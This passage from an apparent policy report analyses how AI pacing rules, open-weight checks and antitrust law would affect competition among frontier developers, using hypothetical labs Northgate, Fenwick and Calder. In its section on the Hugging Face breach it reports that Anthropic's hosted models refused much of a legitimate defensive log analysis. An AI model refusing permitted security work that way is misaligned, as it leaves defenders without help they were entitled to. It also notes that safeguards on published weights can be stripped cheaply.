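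The leading American companies are much closer to each other. Stanford HAI (2026) lists ratings from Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The standard formula for such ratings implies that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. FutureSearch also judged Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be effectively tied.

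xAI and Meta are harder to place. Arena put xAI second, but in August a fund manager told Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) that neither company had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. A Meta employee told Axios much the same about Meta.

Google's releases this autumn show that a rival won't wait while a leader holds back, but they don't yet show how much the leader loses by doing so. Google released the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) promised frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. The model came third on the Artificial Analysis index with 61 points, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model that month, so Google must have trained Neon before the six-week delay could make any difference. Anthropic needs months to turn a pretraining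 run into a product, so customers wouldn't notice the delay until 2027.

### When the rule binds both companies

Fenwick stops gaining on Northgate once it crosses the threshold, because both companies then wait 60 days in every generation. If it crosses after one 60-day wait, it is 60 days behind and stays that far behind.

Anthropic's main rivals are already above the threshold, so a frontier-only rule gives OpenAI or Google no extra time to catch up. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could reasonably take this as a promise that the leaders would keep their places. Amodei also has a reason besides profit for wanting to stay in front, since he thinks a leading company can do more to improve safety practices across the industry. He admits that being ahead also speeds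 up the field.

Hardly any company would support a rule that gave its place to a competitor, so Amodei's wish to keep his company's place isn't strong evidence of a scheme. His company also might not benefit, because a freeze helps whoever is ahead when the law takes effect, and a single model release could change the order before Congress votes.

Equal waits also hurt some companies more than others. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from AI's help. Freedom Bunker reports that METR roughly estimated that share at 80%, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The more a company relies on its own models for research, the more it loses when it can't use the newest one, so the waiting period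 hurts Anthropic most if its models are the best at AI research.

Without any rule, Northgate's lead might grow. Suppose Northgate's models double the speed of its work, while the weaker models of Calder, the challenger with $1 billion in revenue, raise Calder's speed by half. In a year, Northgate would make 24 months' worth of progress at the old speed and Calder 18, so Calder would fall behind by another six months' worth. A challenger in that position might well prefer a rule that kept the companies where they were relative to each other.

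Amodei's fifth principle, under which an agency blocks models that become too capable for their safeguards, would work differently. Suppose Northgate reaches a capability threshold 120 days before Calder and needs 150 days to satisfy the agency. If Calder watches and prepares during that time, and so needs only 60 days, it gets through on day 180, 30 days after Northgate. But if Northgate needs 30 days and Calder 150, the gap doubles to 240 days. The rule therefore favours the company that can meet the safety standard fastest. That could well be Anthropic, which is shifting staff to this work.

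### Learning from the leader's models

The table also assumes that Fenwick would improve just as fast if Northgate slowed down. But followers often learn from leaders by studying their models or by training on those models' answers (distillation). Tom's Hardware reports that many people credit distillation for much of China's recent progress, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such restrictions.

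If Fenwick gets a share k of its progress from Northgate's new models, delaying those models by d days also slows Fenwick, so the gap closes by only (1 − k) × d days. With k at one half and a 60-day delay for each generation, Fenwick would still be 90 days behind after one generation, 60 after two and 30 after three. If k were 1, Fenwick would never catch up. Nobody seems to have measured k for any real developer.

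Northgate could still sell its new model during the waiting period. An exempt rival could buy access and use the model in its own research on the first day, while Northgate's researchers waited two or three months to do the same. Northgate could forbid this in its terms of use, but it would have to detect the rival's work among millions of ordinary requests.

Chinese developers may depend more on chips than on American models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that chips and memory hold them back more than talent, electricity or data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into computation without advanced chips. Qian therefore doubts that an American slowdown would let China gain a significant lead. But Amodei, in a passage Qian quotes, warns that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if American companies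 slow down by more than their lead. The table is closer to Amodei's view, but only because it assumes that the challenger has enough chips to maintain the leader's old speed.

### What a delayed leader keeps

A leader that postpones a training run still has to pay for it later, but can use the chips for something else in the meantime. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion. If the run takes 90 days, six weeks' use of the same chips is worth about $650 million. Northgate could use the chips to serve customers during that time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

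Pretraining is no longer the largest use of chips, however. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of the computation used by OpenAI and Anthropic would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. The share for post-training, which refines a model after pretraining, would rise from about 5% to 55%. Postponing pretraining therefore frees only a small share of a company's chips. A six-week delay may also set the company back by less than six weeks, because it can keep refining the models it already has.

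A leader loses more when it also holds back finished models. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that each week a model is held back lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. Amodei says that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and so probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the closest thing to a real test of how much a leader loses by holding back a model, but the estimate is Amodei's own. *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, quotes the estimate and points out that Anthropic kept releasing products through the autumn.

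The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic will probably lose more sales from this pause than it would from the waiting period.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Prospectuses list a wide range of possible risks, so the warning doesn't show how large the loss would be. Investors seemed unworried when Amodei announced the delay, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI. But some funds had to buy the stock regardless of the news, because the index company MSCI was adding it to its global indexes that day, according to Tech Trenches.

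### A newcomer's first approval

A rule that requires approval before a model's release could hurt challengers badly, even if it exempts everyone below the frontier. Erick Erickson's Townhall column on regulatory capture, which he says Claude largely wrote, predicts that under an approval process based on model size "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". That is wrong about start-ups below the threshold, which wouldn't need approval, but it is a fair concern about Fenwick's first frontier model.

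Fenwick's main problem would be the delay. If it spends $1.2 billion a year and has almost no revenue, a 90-day review would cost it about $300 million before it could sell anything. Northgate would take in nearly $5 billion over the same 90 days from models already on the market. A regulator might also take longer to review a company it has never examined.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is less worried. He suggests that regulators could eventually approve the largest training runs in advance, and later decide whether a company may release the model. He thinks compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does, and that companies already assess risks when they plan runs this expensive. He also argues that governments would raise the threshold over time, and that no start-up could afford the computing for frontier training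 anyway.

This is a good reason to expect that an approval requirement would stop very few start-ups, but it could still stop the rare one that has raised enough money. Legislatures may also fail to raise the threshold, as Belfield assumes they will. He would also let governments make large supplies of advanced chips conditional on joining the scheme, which would give officials a say before a newcomer had trained anything.

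Lawmakers could reduce the danger by setting a firm deadline, after which a model would go on sale unless the regulator had found an unacceptable risk. They could also set a shorter review for models no more capable than those already on the market. A challenger's first frontier model would often qualify, because a challenger starts out behind the leaders. Testers would still need to check the model's behavior, because equally capable models can differ greatly in how well they obey instructions.

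### Capability, capital and customers

The leaders' position depends on more than model quality, because the best model doesn't stay the best for long. Google released Neon nine days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Neon scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index for coding agents and cost $6.86 per task, while Fable scored 58 and cost $15.47. A customer who cared only about coding ability and price would have had reason to switch.

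Data can't be decisive either. FutureSearch credits Google and Meta with by far the most data from their own services, but judged that Anthropic was leading on quality with much less.

Money and chips better explain which companies are in the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg paid for their AI comebacks with profits from their other businesses, according to Axios, though neither has caught up with the leaders. The Epoch Brief reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. Anthropic's spending on computation is quadrupling every year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, a company whose spending is a year behind Anthropic's has a quarter of its computing budget.

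The order within the group then depends on capability, and it can change quickly. A waiting period could let Fenwick catch up technically, but it wouldn't give Fenwick chips. The need to match the leaders' spending keeps out far more companies than any of the proposed rules would.

The Epoch Brief found in June that the open-weight gap had widened slightly since October 2025, even though no American law was slowing the trailing companies. This doesn't support the Townhall column's argument that the gap, which is about four months, "closes on its own unless Washington keeps it open".

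If pacing did slow the frontier, companies would compete more on price and access to customers. An investment strategist told Axios that a company doesn't need the highest-performing and most expensive model to succeed. Google can put its models into products that billions of people already use. Developers of cheap open models would also have more time to win customers before a better model appeared. Anthropic charges more and relies more on model quality, so it could be worse off, unless its customers found switching too much trouble.

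### Which rules favour whom

Disclosure has the smallest competitive effect. It may even help followers, who can copy safety methods from the leaders' reports without paying for the research. But if risk reports are as easy to game as thezvi fears, a company that does the work properly could spend more than a rival that only fills in the forms. He also notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release. A duty to test would change little for them, while a newcomer would have to build or hire a testing team.

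| Kind of rule | Challenger below the threshold | Challenger above it | Who gains most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | No burden, and free information | Small fixed cost | Followers, slightly |
| Testing without a veto | No burden | Fixed cost and some delay | Companies that already test, slightly |
| Approval before training or release | No burden until it crosses | May wait months with nothing to sell | Incumbents, unless reviews are quick |
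| Waiting period | Catches up | Keeps roughly the same distance | Exempt challengers, then whoever leads |
| Capability thresholds | Catches up while leaders are held back | Passes as soon as its safeguards are good enough | The company with the best safeguards |

Amodei's outline combines all five, so one part could undo another's effect. In the simple calculation, two 60-day waits bring Fenwick level with Northgate. Suppose Fenwick then crosses the threshold, and the agency takes 90 days to approve its model but only 30 to approve Northgate's, because it knows Northgate better. Fenwick falls 60 days behind, losing half of the 120 days it gained. If the agency took the same time over both, they would stay level.

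## Would the checks shut out open-weight models?

Most open-weight models are too small to fall under the proposed rules. But a company that trained a model above the threshold and wanted to publish its weights might be unable to meet some of the duties. This is the strongest objection to the claim that frontier-only rules harm no challenger, because giving a model away is one of the few ways to win users from richer companies.

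The dispute intensified in July 2026, when a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and many others signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

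### What a developer can no longer do

A company that keeps its weights secret can close an abuser's account, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that control over other people's copies, and those people can also remove the safeguards. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), removing them from the best open models of the time took less than $2.50 and 45 minutes of work.

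Both sides accept that the release of a model's weights cannot be undone. The signatories of the July letter concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Yoshua Bengio (2024), who calls himself a lifelong supporter of open source, described an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make sexual images of children. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could take the model back.

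### The five principles, one by one

Suppose that the principles are law and that Fenwick, the hypothetical new laboratory, wants to publish the weights of its first frontier model.

Fenwick could carry out the risk assessments, because it controls the model until release. It would have more to assess than Northgate, since it must consider what strangers could do with an altered copy. According to Mynavi News, the first principle also requires companies to disclose serious incidents their models cause. Fenwick could report what happened on its own machines, but it would hear about most other incidents from victims or the press.

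It could also submit to testing before release, but an open and a closed model might deserve different results on the same test. Suppose Fenwick's and Northgate's models both know how to help somebody make a biological weapon, and both refuse. Testers could reasonably pass Northgate's model, because Northgate keeps the safeguards in place and can watch for people who get round them. They would have to judge Fenwick's as if the safeguards were gone. They would also have good reason to examine an open model for longer, because if they missed a danger and found it six months later, they could order Northgate to withdraw its model but could only order Fenwick to stop handing out more copies.

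Fenwick could admit embedded evaluators as easily as Northgate could, and perhaps more easily, since companies restrict evaluators partly to protect their intellectual property and Fenwick is about to give away the most valuable part of its own.

The waiting period is the hardest check to apply to open release. Fenwick's own researchers would have to wait, but if it published the weights on the first day, every other laboratory could use them to build successors at once. To prevent that, Congress might forbid companies to publish weights until the wait was over. Northgate could still sell its new closed model during that period, so the same rule would keep only Fenwick's model off the market. Congress could instead let Fenwick publish but forbid other frontier companies to build successors with the model until the wait ended. Evaluators inside those companies could check whether they complied.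 Exempt and foreign laboratories could still build successors with it, but that is a smaller fault than favouring closed companies.

Under the fifth principle, whether open models can comply depends on the standard the agency sets. If it requires models above some capability threshold to have weights that are secure against theft, no open model above that threshold can comply. If it requires only that a model be safe in the hands of anyone who might hold it, Fenwick could comply by leaving out the dangerous abilities. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open models safer, but he doesn't claim that it solves the problem.

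The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks the conflict is unavoidable because a law cannot both prevent catastrophes and guarantee that anybody may publish any model, whatever the government decides. That is correct, but only for dangerous models. A security standard copied from developers of closed models would also block the release of an open model that had passed every test.

### The shutdown dispute over SB 1047

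California debated this question over SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Supporters of open models feared that only closed developers could comply, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. In early June 2024, legislators exempted models whose owner does not choose who receives a licence, as is usual with open releases. According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, this had already been the bill's intent.

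A second amendment, on 20 June, made the wording ambiguous. It limited the duty to copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer", but also applied it to "a covered model" without that condition. In August, Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune (2024) that the "kill switch" would "shackle open-source development", because programmers would hesitate to build on something that might be deleted. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the duty no longer applied once a model had left its developer's control. Bengio made the same point and said that legislators had designed the exception for open-source developers. Brookings accuses the bill's opponents of several clear misrepresentations, but finds this case more ambiguous because of the June wording.

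In the version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed, a full shutdown applies to training and, beyond that, only to models and modified versions "controlled by a developer". Calvin, who worked for a group that supported the legislation, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill also stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies.

Even so, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned of serious harm to open source as the bill went to the governor. The bill still required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and their tests had to cover what others might do by modifying the model or using it to create another. Brookings acknowledges that a jury might find it careless to publish a model with dangerous capabilities, but adds that ordinary negligence law may already have the same result.

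Earlier that August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) had objected to holding developers responsible for what users do with their models. They wrote that nobody expects the maker of a word processor to guarantee that no one will type a ransom note with it. The comparison is fair for most uses of a language model, but weaker when the model supplies expertise the criminal lacks. The final bill did not cover harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

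Legislators solved the shutdown problem by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls, without reducing what closed companies had to do. Congress may need to copy that limit. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in summer 2026, contains a new emergency shutdown power, according to thezvi. He reports that the first analysis he saw found the bill would not kill open source, but still condemned it because a regulator could move the thresholds.

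### Cheap models and blocked defenders

Critics think restricting open models would do the public a lot of harm, partly by raising prices. The signatories of the July letter argue that open weights let companies pay frontier prices only for problems that need a frontier model and use cheaper, specialised models for everything else. Customers can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases".

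Closed companies therefore have a motive to restrict open ones. David Sacks wrote on 19 July that they "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed the letter a few days later, which counts against his claim. But they gave up nothing by signing, and OpenAI is nevertheless said to be lobbying against open weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

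The second reason is that people who defend computer systems need capable models too. Sacks cited one developer who had used Kimi K3 and claimed that it fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. The July attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how, after detecting the intrusion, the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attacker had done. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The company finished in hours what would usually take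 days, without sending any stolen credentials outside its systems.

Hugging Face first named the models that had failed it in its longer report of 27 July. They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The American Conservative is therefore right about the refusal, but it goes too far in claiming that the open model, GLM-5.2, cleaned up the mess. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis and lists the repairs separately. Fortune (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 also helped detect the attack, but Hugging Face doesn't say which model did that.

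The American Conservative concludes that Anthropic wants others to disarm while it stays armed. Hugging Face concluded more modestly that defenders should have their own capable model ready before an attack. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so it had a strong incentive to draw the stronger conclusion if it believed it.

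The software developer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The incident is a good argument for letting defenders use capable models, but the refusals came from a company's own policy, not from any law. The five principles would matter if testers later blocked a successor to GLM-5.2 for being too good at hacking. Companies with closed models could reduce the damage by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, to another company.

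The incident also doesn't show that open models are safe to publish. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack with closed models, so it provides no evidence about what criminals would do with an open one. Amodei disputes the signatories' view that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. A software company, by contrast, can often repair a flaw within days. The case for open release is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, and testers could treat the two dangers differently instead of setting one limit for all capable models.

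### As open models reach the thresholds

Few open models face these problems yet. The open models that Meta and DeepSeek released in 2024 fell short of 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning assumed that AI computation as a whole grows 4.1-fold a year. If DeepSeek's training runs have grown at that rate since it released V3, they would have passed 10^25, the figure in Anthropic's draft bill, in the autumn of 2025, and will pass 10^26 around May 2027. The thousands of small open models are exempt, but the few that put real pressure on closed companies' prices may soon not be.

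Revenue tests would still spare universities and young start-ups, but not Meta, from most of the duties in the state laws. The capability thresholds that Anthropic wants introduced later could apply to a dangerous open model of any size.

Exempt developers also have less reason to take part when officials write the standards. In a letter about SB 1047, House Science Committee Democrats warned that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulator to protect their power. A standard for securing weights, drafted with five companies that mostly keep theirs secret, could easily become a barrier to open-weight models even if no one intended it.

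Open-source organisations have supported some forms of oversight. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" in 2024, and asked lawmakers to divide the duties between a model's developers and its users. The July letter, which Hugging Face also signed, praises rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Neither letter endorses compulsory outside evaluators. The July letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a product that the maker can recall, but a published model cannot be recalled once harm has been demonstrated.

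### Models published abroad

An American law can stop an American company from publishing a model. It can also punish a foreign developer that has staff or property in the United States, but it can't do much about one that has neither. Congress could forbid American companies to use untested foreign models, or American websites to host them, but people could still download copies from servers abroad.

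Amodei opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. He argues that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to work for legitimate American businesses. He also concedes that it "would protect US AI companies from competition". He prefers to restrict chip sales and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which would slow Chinese developers before they had a model to publish. Those measures would also protect American companies from competition, even if that isn't their purpose.

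He also admits that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. Without such an agreement, strict rules for American open models could leave the market to Chinese ones, which already dominate it according to Axios, and people could still download models that pose the same dangers. American testers could still examine a foreign model as soon as it appeared and tell defenders what to prepare for. That would give hospitals and power companies a chance to repair their software, but it would help little against a biological weapon.

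## Would an agreement to slow down be a cartel?

Under current American law, rival AI companies probably couldn't agree on when to train or release their models, even if they sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster. They have much more freedom to warn each other about dangers. Congress could impose the same delay by statute without creating a cartel in the legal sense, though the effect on customers might be the same.

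### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban many ordinary business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, describes two ways of deciding what is unreasonable. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or limit output, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without asking what effect they had. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

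A joint limit on the pace of development resembles a limit on output because AI companies compete largely by releasing better models sooner. If Northgate and Calder agree that neither will release a new model before June, their customers go without the better models that competition would have given them by then. Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction, and that its form would matter a great deal. A promise to slow down together would look much worse than a joint investment in safety research in which each company kept its own timetable. The resemblance isn't perfect, since both companies could still sell as much access to their existing models as they liked. A court might want to examine the effects of such an unfamiliar agreement before condemning it.

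Section 1 also requires an agreement, so Anthropic did not violate it by delaying pretraining on its own. Within hours of that announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Two companies may separately decide to slow down after reading each other's statements. But if they exchange promises, even informal ones, a court can find that they made an agreement.

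### Safety as a defence

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prevented engineers from competing on price for a client's work. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that courts applying the rule of reason consider how an agreement affects competition, and that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. It therefore didn't try to find out whether the society was right about the danger. An industry that believes competition is dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption.

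The ruling rests on the assumption that "competition will produce not only lower prices, but also better goods and services". Kallay (2025) attributes this assumption to Congress in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay Delivers Virtual Remarks*, a Justice Department speech about airlines. AI companies could argue that customers' choices cannot prevent a catastrophe that would harm people who never bought the product, but the engineers lost their case even though a collapsing bridge also harms strangers.

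Good intentions do little to protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who refused to take on poor defendants' cases until the city paid higher fees, although better pay might have improved the defence. Holland & Knight concludes that no safety argument is likely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production. Courts have a practical reason to be strict, because they would otherwise have to decide how dangerous each industry's products are, and most industries could point to some danger.

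### The waiver and its critics

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. A footnote mentions government mediation as an alternative. The waiver is narrower than the plan it was supposed to support, because it would let companies discuss a limit on progress but not adopt one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request to Congress and regulators as a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The companies would need something closer to that for the second step of Amodei's plan.

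Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded three days after the essay appeared. Speaking for himself, he said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he thought the combination sounded like "moat-digging". Lina Khan, one of his predecessors, thought existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under Biden, said genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

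PYMNTS reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest in stopping them. His objection would still apply if their motives were good, because no outsider could speak for the companies and customers affected.

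Even OpenAI said it could manage without a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He cited the airlines as a precedent. Airlines can warn each other about a faulty part without agreeing to cancel flights. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that the AI companies' talks also appeared to be about safety, with no general slowdown on the agenda. So Lehane and Kanter may be right that safety talks need no waiver, and Amodei may still be right that a joint slowdown needs one.

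On 23 July, seven weeks before the essay, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. NDTV Profit describes it as a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by supporters of the bill who helped develop the proposal, says the bill would also protect companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI.

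Under the bill, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address the listed risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop them. Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely under these conditions. The conditions might even be too strict, because a delay that makes the public safer can also save the companies money, and a rival could use any email that mentions the savings to argue that safety wasn't the only purpose. On the other hand, the companies would only have to notify the department, which may not know enough about the technology to object in time. Asianet Newsable reports that an unnamed source told Bloomberg in September that lawmakers had folded the bill into an annual defence bill.

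### What the law already allows

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection by guaranteeing that courts will judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, a private plaintiff who wins can collect only actual damages, instead of the triple damages normally available in antitrust cases. But the act generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts the partners' other research. Northgate and Calder could use it to set up a joint laboratory that studies deception in AI models, but not to agree to do less research on capabilities. Just Security adds that formal ventures suit this work badly, because researchers who find a flaw need to contact another company quickly.

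Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, to find out whether the agency would challenge a plan. An answer often takes months. A favorable one reduces the risk of a federal case but doesn't stop customers, competitors or states from suing. Courts in those cases may still find an agency's guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq.

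Companies have had no general guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines that the agencies had issued in 2000. Those guidelines defined "safety zones", kinds of collaboration that the agencies would not normally challenge. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking them in May, but had published nothing by July. Ferguson complained that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". Through new guidelines, he could give AI companies some of the certainty they want without supporting an exemption.

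The Justice Department has shown more willingness to help. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of its antitrust division, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but still had to prevent unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September his successor, Stanley Woodward, was considering updating a 2014 statement that allowed companies to share information about cyber threats. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet the frontier companies and that none had yet asked to.

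Uncertainty about antitrust law seems to discourage some useful work. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of antitrust concerns. But Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

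### Sharing findings, agreeing tests, agreeing dates

Suppose Northgate discovers a way to trick its model into helping with a cyberattack, and suspects that Calder's model has the same flaw. If it tells Calder, both companies can repair their models. Competition suffers a little, because Northgate can no longer offer a safer product than Calder's and has less to gain from looking for the next flaw. But the benefit of fixing a dangerous flaw in both models far outweighs that harm.

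But some findings reveal commercial plans. A report that an unreleased model can design a virus shows competitors how capable the model is, and perhaps when it will go on sale. Mondaq therefore separates technical threat information from discussions of capabilities, training investment and release dates. Companies could send sensitive findings through an agency that removes the commercial details. Cooperation against distillation is harder to judge, because it both keeps dangerous abilities from spreading and protects the companies from cheaper competitors.

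Common tests would make models easier to compare and stop developers from choosing easy tests. But companies would have less incentive to design better ones, and a danger that the common tests missed could go unnoticed everywhere. The greater risk is that the tests keep competitors out. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when its competitor's model can pass.

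Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring once abused a safety standard to block a competitor. In 1980 they recruited people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic pipe, a cheaper alternative that they called a fire hazard. They won narrowly. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest of these companies. AI companies could use a standard for securing model weights against open-weight models in the same way.

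OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are reportedly planning a standards body for the industry. Altman told employees that the effort would have to go ahead without relying on the US government to lead it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Such a body would do less harm to competition if smaller developers could vote in it and companies remained free to release a model that failed its standards. The Frontier Model Forum is a poor precedent for including smaller developers because it has no start-ups among its members.

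An agreement on when to train or release models could improve safety the most, but would also restrict competition the most. Suppose Northgate wants to give the government 90 days to examine a model before release, instead of the 30 days in the current voluntary review. If Northgate does this alone, Calder can sell a similar model 60 days earlier. If both promise to wait, the delay puts neither at a disadvantage, and the government gets three times as long to look for dangers.

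A delay would cost customers money. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, was $8.61 cheaper per coding task than Claude Fable 5.2. If Google had agreed to hold Neon back for 60 days, a customer that ran 100,000 of these tasks on Fable during that time would have paid $861,000 more than it would have with Neon. Antitrust law exists to prevent this kind of loss, even if the companies never discussed prices.

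The companies could limit the loss by agreeing on a condition instead of a date. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to meet agreed alignment standards before further development or release. Northgate and Calder would still compete to meet the standards first. But they would have decided together what neither may sell, so a court could still condemn the agreement.

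### When Congress sets the limit

If Congress required a 60-day waiting period, a company that obeyed would not be making an agreement with its competitors. Companies may also campaign for the law together. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act did not forbid railroads from lobbying jointly for laws against truckers, even though the railroads wanted to hurt a competitor. An agency would set and enforce the limits in Amodei's November outline, so the legal charge of running a cartel doesn't apply to them.

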